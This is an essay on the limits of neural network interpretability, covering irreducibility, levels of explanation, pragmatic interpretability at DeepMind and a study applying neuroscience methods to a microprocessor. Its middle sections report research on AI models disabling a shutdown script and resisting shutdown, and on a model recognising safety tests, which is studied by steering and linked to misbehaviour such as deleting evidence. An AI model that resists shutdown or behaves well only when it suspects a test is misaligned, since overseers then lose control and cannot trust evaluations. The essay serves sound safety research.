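| 3 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 110010001 |

The middle cells are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and so on, and no one has found a pattern in the column. No one has proved that a shortcut is impossible. But parts of the automaton are easy to predict. From the second step on, rows begin alternately with 11001 and 11011, so the row after a million steps begins with 11001. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets" of reducibility.

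In 2024 Wolfram applied the idea to neural networks. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* describes a cellular automaton with three colours and a rule with 27 entries, one for each combination of colours in three neighbouring cells. Wolfram wanted a rule that produced a pattern that died out after exactly 40 steps. Starting from a rule that did nothing, he repeatedly changed one entry at random and discarded changes that moved the result away from this goal. He eventually found a rule that worked. Different runs produced different rules, and he could see no clear mechanism in any of them.

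Wolfram obtained similar results with grids in which each cell could follow one of two rules. A person can make a pattern last exactly 50 steps by placing a single copy of one rule in the right cell. Random changes usually produced something much more complicated that also worked. He concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to work, and that people should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of a trained network.

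Wolfram's experiments demonstrate that a selection process can find solutions without a readable design, even when a readable one exists. But he concluded that there was no mechanism largely from pictures of the patterns. A picture of the network that multiplies modulo 113 would have looked just as unintelligible before someone analysed it with discrete logarithms. His goals, such as making a pattern die after exactly 40 steps, are also arbitrary and give training little structure to learn, whereas grammar and arithmetic have rules that a network can exploit. How much of a language model lies in what Wolfram calls pockets of computational reducibility is an empirical question that experiments on his automata can't settle.

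Irreducibility also matters little for a single output, because running a network once is fast, even if nobody can predict its answer without running it. Developers more often want to know whether a model will ever do something on inputs they have not tried. A shortcut would be valuable there, and it would not have to predict every detail. The Busy Beaver deciders, for example, did not have to predict machines' tapes to prove that the machines would never halt.

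### Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI must be partly unexplainable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws the strongest conclusion from such results. He argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation could be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He exempts simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

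In one argument, he treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the system. To be useful, the explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep everything relevant to the decision. No method can shorten every string of binary digits without losing information, because there are $2^N$ strings of length $N$ but only $2^N - 1$ shorter ones, and each string would need its own shorter version. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten or more digits.

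The counting is correct, but it covers all possible strings, most of which look random. Computers can compress text and pictures because real files have patterns. Yampolskiy needs a separate reason to think that an advanced AI's decisions are incompressible. He replies that an AI limited to explainable decisions would make worse ones, but this assumes what he set out to prove, that the best decision is sometimes unexplainable.

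Yampolskiy gives the example of a network that approves or refuses loans using 100 facts about each applicant. He argues that listing every fact and weight would be useless, while naming only the top two facts would be inaccurate, since the other 98 also contributed. But if two facts, such as an applicant's income and debts, guarantee a refusal whatever the other 98 are, then naming those two gives a short and accurate reason for the refusal. Adolfi and colleagues call this a "sufficient reason" and prove that finding the smallest one is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. A given decision also may not have a short one. Yampolskiy is therefore right that accurate explanations can be long or hard to find, but his example doesn't show that they must be.

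Another of Yampolskiy's arguments uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable within it. If decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He cautions that this correspondence may not preserve what the decisions mean. If it doesn't, the conclusion does not follow, because an easily explained decision could correspond to an unprovable statement. We can always prove that a particular network gave a particular output by writing out its arithmetic.

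The argument works better if an explanation has to prove that a decision was correct. Yampolskiy has this in mind when he says that a chess program could explain giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Some correct decisions may have no such proof. But when a program loses its queen through a mistake, the move also has an explanation, although nobody can prove it was correct.

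Yampolskiy's most plausible argument is that some explanations may be too long or intricate for any person to follow, as advanced physics is for a small child. He compares people to simple machines that cannot recognise patterns that more powerful machines can, but he concedes that people with unlimited time would not be limited in this way. The comparison therefore supports a limit in practice but leaves open Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, in which people have plenty of time and notes. Yampolskiy also distinguishes being unable to predict an AI from being unable to explain it.

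## The view that there is no single bottom level

In his loan example, Yampolskiy treats an explanation as inaccurate if it leaves out anything that contributed to the decision. Hardly any scientific explanation would pass that test, because scientists usually stop long before they have mentioned everything. Some philosophers think scientists are right to stop, because an explanation ends where it has served its purpose, and different purposes lead to different stopping places. If these philosophers are correct, searching for the one true bottom layer of a neural network is a mistake.

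### Where scientists stop

*Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) examines how biologists explain things, and one of its examples is the electrical signal in a nerve cell. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. When a signal spreads along the cell's membrane, the voltage change repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped part of a protein, which turns and opens a channel. Other parts of the protein then bend into the opening, where their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow in, and the voltage inside rises to as much as 50 millivolts positive.

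A physicist could go on to ask how chemical bonds hold the protein together, which would require quantum mechanics, but neurobiologists rarely do. Machamer and colleagues say that neurobiologists' explanations "bottom out" in molecules and ions, meaning that neurobiologists accept these as unproblematic for their purposes. Other neurobiologists, who study the behaviour of whole animals, stop at a much higher level. The stopping point can also change over time. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers explained things by shapes and motions, such as fitting and pushing, and later chemists and researchers of electricity added attraction, repulsion and energy. Machamer and colleagues accept that some problem may yet require biologists to look below the level of chemical bonds.

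Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, add that levels belong to particular mechanisms. Stars and starfish both have parts within parts, but no layer of a star is at the same level as a layer of a starfish. Similarly, "the level of features" may not be the same thing in a vision network and a language model. They also distinguish two meanings of "level". In the first, a part is at a lower level than the whole, as a logic gate is in the four-bit adder. In the second, descriptions of the same whole device are at different levels, such as "it adds" and "its gates pass carries from column to column".

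How biologists work does not settle whether there is a bottom level, since they might be ignoring one for convenience. In *Is There a Fundamental Level?* (2003), the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer asked what evidence there is that nature has a lowest level. Physicists once thought atoms were indivisible. They then found electrons, protons and neutrons, and later quarks, and some have proposed that quarks have parts too. Schaffer thinks this history gives no reason to expect a last layer, and recommends leaving the question open. He argues that if the levels go down forever, there is no bottom level whose contents are more real than molecules or people.

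This argument does not apply well to neural networks. A trained network is a mathematical object whose definition ends with the weights and the operations that use them. A weight of 0.37 is not made of smaller weights. Someone who denies that networks have a single bottom level therefore has to grant that the arithmetic is one kind of bottom level, and argue that explanations of behaviour need not end there. To do so, they must explain why a higher level is more than a convenience.

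### When a pattern is real

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave such an account in *Real Patterns* (1991). He considered a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so the picture shows five black bars separated by white gaps. He then looked at copies with different amounts of random noise. The bars are obvious with a little noise but disappear at 50%.

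Suppose the noise flips some dots from black to white or white to black. A list of all the dots takes 900 bits, one for each dot. We could instead state the rule for the bars and then list the exceptions. Naming one dot takes 10 bits, because there are 900 positions and 10 bits can distinguish 1,024. When there are many exceptions, it takes fewer bits to number every possible set of that many dots and give the number of the right set. The table compares the two methods. Both columns include 10 bits for the number of exceptions, and the rule for the bars would add the same small amount to every row.

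| Dots flipped | Exceptions | Bits, naming each one | Bits, numbering the sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 80 |
| 10% | 90 | 910 | 428 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,260 | 735 |
| A third | 300 | 3,010 | 831 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,510 | 905 |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, even if nobody has found it. At 10% noise, someone who knew only the first method would see no saving, but the second method takes less than half of the 900 bits, so the bars are real. At 50% noise, neither method saves any bits. Similarly, the networks that multiply modulo 113 had a short description before anyone thought of using discrete logarithms.

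People can also leave the exceptions out. At 10% noise, the rule for the bars alone is very short and gets nine dots in ten right, which is enough for someone who only wants to recognise the picture. Dennett allowed that two people might see different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate. Each person decides how much to treat as noise, but the data determine how often each is right. Both could win money by betting against someone who saw no pattern. Which does better depends on how much errors matter and how much effort the more detailed pattern takes.

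Dennett's standard gives us a reason to take higher-level patterns seriously. But different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so we cannot use the standard to determine which patterns a network uses to compute its answers.

### Precision in a neural network

In *Dmitry's Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) applies a similar idea to interpretability. He argues that we can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision".

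He illustrates this with two extremes. At one, a researcher could claim to have explained a large language model with a table of which token tends to follow each sequence of two or three tokens. Such a table accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and the finished model. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. An untrained network that gives them all the same probability has a loss of 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,000. If the table has a loss of 4 and the trained model a loss of 2, the table accounts for 77% of the improvement. But a loss of 4 is equivalent to choosing among 55 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 to choosing among about seven. Vaintrob notes that even a very small transformer beats such a table.

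At the other extreme, a researcher could try to explain every number the network produces, including the noise. Some of this noise comes from the training data, which contain errors and are only a sample of the possible data. Some comes from random choices during training, such as the starting weights. Some would remain however long training lasted, because a network of neurons that replace negative totals with zero can only produce functions made of straight pieces, which can't match a smooth curve exactly.

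Vaintrob argues that requiring an interpretation to explain everything that helps the network is too demanding a standard. Networks often have spare capacity, which they can use to memorise individual training examples. Each memorised example lowers the training loss a little, and no useful interpretation could describe them all. Counting only what helps on unseen text excludes some of them but not others. If fans of an obscure story have posted the same quotation a few dozen times, it will probably appear in both the training and test data, so memorising it helps on the test, although it is less important than knowing about Paris. Vaintrob concludes that memorising and generalising are ends of a continuous range, and that researchers have to say which part of the range they want to explain.

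Vaintrob proposes varying the precision by damaging the model. A known algorithm combines training steps with random changes to the weights to find nearby weights with a somewhat higher loss. He expects this to destroy first whatever takes a lot of information to store but does little to reduce the loss, such as the quotation. Researchers could then check whether a circuit found in the full model survives in the damaged versions. He does not report any such experiments, and he is not sure that loss is the best measure of precision, because some transformers could lower their loss just by becoming more confident in their top predictions.

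Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend the remark, crediting the idea to the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose. They say people must choose a metric as well as a scale, because "precise" can mean different things. An explanation might predict a model's output correctly on 999 of 1,000 inputs and be completely wrong on the last. It would be nearly perfect by average accuracy but worthless by its worst case. Average accuracy would suit someone who wants to know how a model usually translates French, but not someone checking whether it ever gives instructions for making a weapon.

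Physicists have a systematic way to find out which details matter at a given scale, called renormalisation, and Vaintrob is among those who hope to adapt it to neural networks. One step of it can be as simple as averaging. Take a long row of coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as −1. Replace each pair of neighbours with their average, then multiply by $\sqrt{2}$ so that the spread of the numbers stays the same:

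$$x' = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

The new row contains −1.41, 0 and 1.41, with 0 twice as common as either of the others. A second row has the same average and spread as the coin tosses, but three in four of its numbers are 0 and the rest are 2 or −2 with equal probability. To compare the shapes of the second row and the coin tosses, we can raise every number to the fourth power and take the average, which is larger when extreme values are more common.

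| Row | At the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Mostly zeros | 4 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 3.125 |

Both rows approach 3, the value for the bell curve, so after enough steps nobody can tell them apart. The average and the spread remain as the other differences disappear, much as most details of atoms drop out of the theory of gases.

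This method is harder to apply to neural networks because the neurons in a layer, unlike coin tosses in a row, come in no meaningful order. Researchers have to decide which ones to combine. The method also works best when scales are far apart, like the sizes of an atom and a room. If behaviours in a language model range continuously from reciting one memorised quotation to following the rules of grammar, there may be no gap between scales at which to stop combining.

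### Concepts, aims and several levels at once

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the aims of the person who wants it and on the concepts and assumptions they start with. Crude control over a model, for example, requires less detail than a guarantee about its behaviour. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that features are directions and that only a few are active at a time, even if they believe the method reveals the network's own features. Popular versions of the method also assume that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. No method can separate a mixture into its true sources without some assumption like these, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers should choose their assumptions openly.

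They still hold that each network has a single ideal explanation, rather than many equally good ones. This explanation consists of the network's own computations over the representations it has learned, and researchers are trying to match it. They argue that when an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass tests for representing something, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the explanation to be far from the truth. This is a good reason to believe a successful explanation, but a weak reason to think that only one can succeed. The adder can be explained in terms of gates or in terms of columns and carries, and both explanations are right and predict what happens inside it.

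He and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion, that researchers should study a system at several levels and use each level to check the others. For example, knowing that the adder adds narrows down the algorithms it might use, but still leaves both the ordinary design and carry-lookahead. A lower-level observation can decide between the two. The outputs for 11 + 6 pass through 13, 9 and 1 before settling at 17, which points to carries that move one column at a time, as in the ordinary design.

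For AI, He and colleagues use the example of deception. At the highest level, researchers have to say what would count as lying for a language model and when a lie succeeds. They can then ask how the model represents the truth and how it combines this with whatever leads it to say something else. Finally, they can look for the parts of the network that do this and see whether they are in one place or spread throughout. In 2024, He and colleagues found that most research had concentrated on the last question and that the first had received little attention. A researcher who has not settled what a lie is could easily find a circuit that distinguishes true statements from false ones and describe it as a lie detector.

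Machamer et al. hold that explanation stops where it has served its purpose, so a biologist who ignores quantum mechanics need not be missing anything she wants to know. He et al., by contrast, think that no level gives a complete picture alone, so anyone who stops at one has an incomplete understanding.

### What makes an explanation right

If the right level of explanation depends on a person's purpose, it may seem that no explanation is more faithful than another. Someone could then defend any account of a network by saying it suits their purpose.

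Pluralists, who accept several levels of explanation, can answer that we choose the level of an explanation but not whether it succeeds at that level. An engineer may describe the adder by its wires, and an accountant by its sums. But an engineer who claims that the wire out of the twos column carries an eight is wrong whatever her purpose, because holding that wire at 0 makes some answers too low by four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness fits this answer, because once someone has chosen a set of inputs and a level of detail, it is a matter of fact whether the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations.

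In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues defend this position for neural networks. They reject the assumption of a "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide a network into parts regardless of what one wants to explain. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. They also use this point to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They argue that a mechanism can have parts of any size, so researchers looking for mechanisms need not treat the smallest parts as the most important or the most real.

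The answer works only if people set their standard before they test the explanation. Otherwise, a researcher whose account of a language model is no better than a table of short sequences can always say she wanted no more precision than that. The answer also does not settle what to do when two explanations at the same level of detail divide a network differently and both predict it well. How often this happens, if at all, is a question for experiments.

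Knowing the purpose of an explanation also does not always settle how detailed it must be. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that a system's opacity depends on what someone wants to know and what they already know. But they argue that safety requires an account of how the whole system works, because the account has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone, which ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

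In this case, describing some neurons was enough, without tracing individual weights. But a developer who looked only at CLIP's test scores would not have known that she needed to look further. Biologists can ignore quantum mechanics because they have a long record of cases in which it made no difference to their work, but developers who want to rule out every dangerous behaviour in a new model have no such record for deciding which details they can ignore.

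## The view that partial understanding is the right goal

Companies release new AI models before anyone has fully explained the old ones. Some researchers have concluded that interpretability should aim for whatever partial understanding helps with a particular problem, and that they should judge their work by whether it helps.

One of them is Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds on a circle and now runs a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his colleagues announced that they no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering.

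### Why the team changed its aim

The team thought near-complete explanations of large models were still far off, while very incomplete ones had produced useful results. It pictured a network as having some readable structure that determines the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help it perform well. Researchers have made progress on the readable structure but very little on the rules of thumb. Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that safety researchers could previously only speculate about, so there were more urgent problems to work on.

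The team is making a claim about how most interpretability researchers should spend their time now. It says full reverse engineering might work with more time and money, and it wants some researchers to keep trying.

Nanda had explained part of his reasoning in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had once thought interpretability had a small chance of making an enormous difference to safety, and now thought it had a large chance of making a medium one. He no longer expected it to guarantee that a model isn't deceiving people, and he didn't expect any other field to do so either. One reason, Wiblin suggested, is that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, the deception could be in the other 10%.

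Nanda instead proposes finding deception with "medium" reliability and combining several imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. If three safeguards each miss one case in ten, and their failures are independent, only one case in a thousand will get past all three. But the failures may not be independent. For example, a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass several tests for the same reason.

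### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team ties its projects to proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can test yet, such as finding the hidden aims of a future model. In one example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged others to discover it. Success at a good proxy task should convince people that they have made progress toward the real goal. On a badly chosen task, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well and still miss lies that a model doesn't announce.

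A proxy task can also be a prediction. A researcher who thinks she understands a mechanism predicts the effect of a change, then checks. Gao and colleagues did this when they used the bracket circuit to predict their model's mistakes. DeepMind's team is wary of findings from very small models, however, because those findings may not carry over to large ones. Researchers can start from curiosity, but the team recommends a time limit, often two weeks, after which they look for a task that shows whether they have found anything.

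The team also tries the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems on a computer that was due to shut it down before it finished. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like resistance to human control. The team read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, rather than examining its activations, and found that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the problems, the model always complied.

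The reasoning alone would have been weak evidence. Nanda told Wiblin about models that gave inconsistent answers when researchers swapped the order of two elements in a question about their atomic numbers. Each time, the models wrote plausible reasoning that never mentioned the order. Changing the prompt was the real test of the explanation in the shutdown experiment. The explanation may not apply to other models, though, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

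Other evidence favours starting with simple methods. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues report that writing a better prompt often controls a model more effectively than changing its activations. They add that current tools for reading activations have not given AI agents a clear advantage when they investigate other models.

### How sparse autoencoders lost to a simpler method

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned features. The team compared versions by how accurately they reproduced the activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what researchers could do with a smaller error. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that a smaller error may not make the features more useful.

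By April 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team had tried the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared two kinds of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A linear probe scores the activations as Zou and colleagues' reading vector does, but its weights are learned from labelled examples. A sparse probe uses an autoencoder to turn the activations into features, then classifies the request using only a few of them.

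The researchers expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit coincidences in its training examples, whereas a few meaningful features should capture only what matters. The researchers trained both kinds of probe on about 4,000 requests to a Google model with 9 billion weights, then tested them on 3,850 requests of different kinds. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text designed to trick a model into complying, and the jailbreaks in the test differed from those in training. Some harmless requests contained harmful text. For instance, some in training were instructions to count the words in a harmful request, while some in the test were instructions to repeat one in capitals.

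The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A probe using a single feature could not even classify its training examples well. With about 20 features, the sparse probe did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

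The autoencoder did help the researchers improve their data. Its features revealed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers removed these differences before the comparison. This may have helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple methods could detect such faults about as well. In that study, sparse autoencoders sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results.

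Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, but they did not call the method useless or tell others to abandon it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after his team announced its new approach, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers do not know what is happening in a model, but that they do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

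The linear probe's success does not mean that anyone understands how the model represents harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model has a single concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder missed, or has no such concept and the probe was combining many other concepts.

### The model that recognised its tests

Nanda's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its 2025 report on testing that model, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing a company's secrets and can delete the evidence before an inspection. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of its responses it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fortune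 (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that also tested the model, could not rule out that its low rates of deception were partly due to recognizing tests.

To find out, Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress the recognition by steering the model, much as Zou and colleagues had done with honesty. They made four vectors, each the difference in activations between two short prompts, such as one stating that the model was being tested and another stating that it was talking with a user. They took ten more from a sparse autoencoder, using features for things such as fiction or suspicious content. In each test, they subtracted a multiple of one vector at every token of a scenario. All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. The table shows the results for the 100 scenarios and two other sets.

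| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test, before suppression | Misbehaviour before | Highest rate of misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also suppressed ten random features by the same amount as the chosen ones. In the 100 scenarios, suppressing the random features reduced talk of tests by less and caused no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the content of the chosen features mattered.

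DeepMind's team is too generous in describing the episode as interpretability researchers repairing a broken safety test. The 8–9% is the highest rate that any vector produced, and most produced 0–5%. Anthropic's researchers had also adjusted the strength of the changes to get the largest effect they could without making the model incoherent. The figure therefore does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. Anthropic concluded, more modestly, that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even with that recognition suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4.

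The researchers understood little about how the suppression worked. They knew roughly what the vectors represented and that removing them changed the model's behaviour, but they had not traced how recognising a test leads to better behaviour. It might make the model hide bad tendencies, or it might only remind the model of its ethical principles. Anthropic also could not rule out that some vectors mixed recognition of tests with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would have weakened both. The change may also have damaged the model's reasoning, because in one scenario the altered model deleted incriminating files without first writing out any reasoning, which is unusual when models misbehave on their own.

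To see whether the features mattered when nobody was interfering with them, the researchers examined 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

Sparse autoencoders contributed more here than Nanda suggested in his talk. He said that work towards near-complete understanding had been useless in this case, and that subtracting the difference between a single pair of prompts was enough. Nobody needed a circuit, but in further tests with longer interactions, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios, and the other was an autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content. The researchers had noticed that feature because it became more active on the tempting scenarios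 as training went on. This fits Nanda's own view that sparse autoencoders are best for finding things nobody was looking for.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, recognising tests has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

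### Objections to aiming for usefulness

Some AI safety researchers object that people who choose projects for their foreseeable benefits will miss the most important discoveries. Newton could not have predicted what people would do with mechanics, especially before he had worked out the theory. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives more recent examples of discoveries about networks that had practical benefits. Research on induction heads, the attention heads that carry out the induction circuit, led to better language models of a different design. The discovery of register tokens, which give an image model extra places to store information, improved vision transformers.

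DeepMind's team accepts that the objection may be right and says its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. The team still thinks the field does too much of it, because many interpretability researchers enjoy it most. The two recent examples also came from partial explanations, so they support letting researchers follow their curiosity but give little reason to aim for complete understanding.

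Gao argues for completeness more directly, on the grounds that a method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector produces no error message when it fails. For example, one that reduces abusive language on a standard test may have no effect on new slang or in another language.

Nanda gave Wiblin an example of an intervention that seemed to work better than it did. Researchers had altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if one fact had replaced another. Later work suggested that the change had made the link to Rome so strong that it overrode everything else. If someone wrote that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered Rome. A developer who tried to delete dangerous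 knowledge from a model could similarly believe the deletion had worked when the knowledge was still there.

Pragmatists can reply that varied tests often expose such failures without a complete explanation, as the question about Obama did. Barez and colleagues recommend continually checking interventions during real use and combining them with other safeguards. They also consider ambitious interpretability more robust to a deceptive model than pragmatic interpretability, but harder to apply to large models. That advantage is hypothetical for now, because nobody has a complete explanation of a large model.

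In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh objects that judging interpretability by task scores will crowd out work aimed at understanding models. Pragmatists compare methods that look inside a model with methods that skip this extra work. He expects the projects that survive to be those that win this comparison, whether or not they explain how the model works. He thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score.

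DeepMind's team answers that a proxy task can test understanding, as searching for a model's hidden aim does. That holds for some tasks, but the test of sparse autoencoders compared them with linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The results gave the team good reason to use linear probes as monitors that need little compute, but did not show whether the model has a concept of harmful intent.

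## Does a complete record of the parts explain the whole?

More time and better tools should eventually let us explain large language models if their size is the only obstacle. But a list of parts may not be enough to explain a system of any size. We can test this on smaller systems, because people have complete or nearly complete records of a 1970s processor, a worm's nervous system, an operating-system kernel and a circuit of 100 cells.

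### A games chip as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a computer chip, the MOS 6502, with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains. This chip and a nearly identical version ran early home computers and the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors. The group's simulator gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run classic video games.

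The idea came from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether biologists' methods would let them fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) tells a similar story. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with a faulty display all have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that a computer needs its video card to show video, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

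Researchers can check their conclusions about a chip because engineers already know how it works. The 6502 fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and fetches the next. An instruction might send two numbers to the arithmetic unit, which contains an adder much like the four-bit one. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this organisation each method would recover. They recorded the chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as if they were behaviours of an animal.

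The researchers first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, while 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors perform small operations, such as adding two digits, which one game may need during start-up and another may not. Someone who did not know this might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

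We learned much more from ablation in the four-bit adder, where holding one carry wire at 0 showed what the wire was for. But there we could choose the inputs and read the whole output as a number. Jonas and Kording got only three yes-or-no results for each transistor, from games that use many parts of the chip at once. They agree that ablation would have been more informative if they had controlled the code and made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

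Neuroscientists often plot how strongly a neuron fires against some property of what an animal sees, and call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording did the same for transistors, plotting how often each one switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few switched on much more often at a particular brightness, but the five examples in the paper have no direct role in setting it. They probably just switched on more often at some stages of a game than at others. A tuning curve would be weak evidence about a neuron in an artificial network too, so it matters that Olah and colleagues also rebuilt their curve detectors by hand.

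The third method, dimension reduction, approximates thousands of signals as weighted sums of a few new signals. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors during Space Invaders to six signals, and compared these with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they knew. One of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are correct, but they reveal nothing about instructions, registers or adders. They could name the six signals only because they already had the list of 25.

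Other methods gave similar results. In the table, a register holds one number, and the accumulator is the register that collects the results of arithmetic.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types, such as ones that store digits and ones that reverse a signal | All the transistors are physically of one type, and their roles depend on the circuits around them |
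| Averaging the activity in each region of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, but during Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |

### What the neuroscientists' methods lacked

Some neuroscientists thought the test was unfair. When Jonas presented it at a workshop, some of the audience accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). The methods were basic. Jonas and Kording call them "classic" and say that graduate students learn them. They also admit that their data missed much of what the chip can do because they recorded only the start of three games. So the study doesn't rule out that better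 methods, or the same methods in better experiments, would reveal more about how the chip works.

Critics also object that a chip is not like a brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News that the comparison was "provocative, but misleading". Brains behave somewhat randomly, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and change as they learn. Jonas and Kording reply that most such differences should make the chip easier to understand. This is fair for randomness and spare circuits, which make the effects of damage harder to interpret. Sejnowski's point about software is stronger. The 6502 runs any program it is given, so nobody could have found Donkey Kong in its transistors. In a brain, he says, "the software is the hardware". A trained network is like a brain in this respect, because its weights contain what it has learned. But researchers can record everything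 in the network and repeat any experiment, as they can with the chip.

Another reply is that people do understand the 6502. Engineers designed it, so they had the right concepts before they had the transistors. But engineers can also work backwards on chips that someone else designed. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), an overview of such work, cites several methods for finding functional modules in a plain list of gates and connections. To find an adder, for example, an engineer could search for groups of gates with three inputs and two outputs that add one column of binary digits, then check whether each group's carry feeds the next. This works only for someone who already knows what an adder is. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

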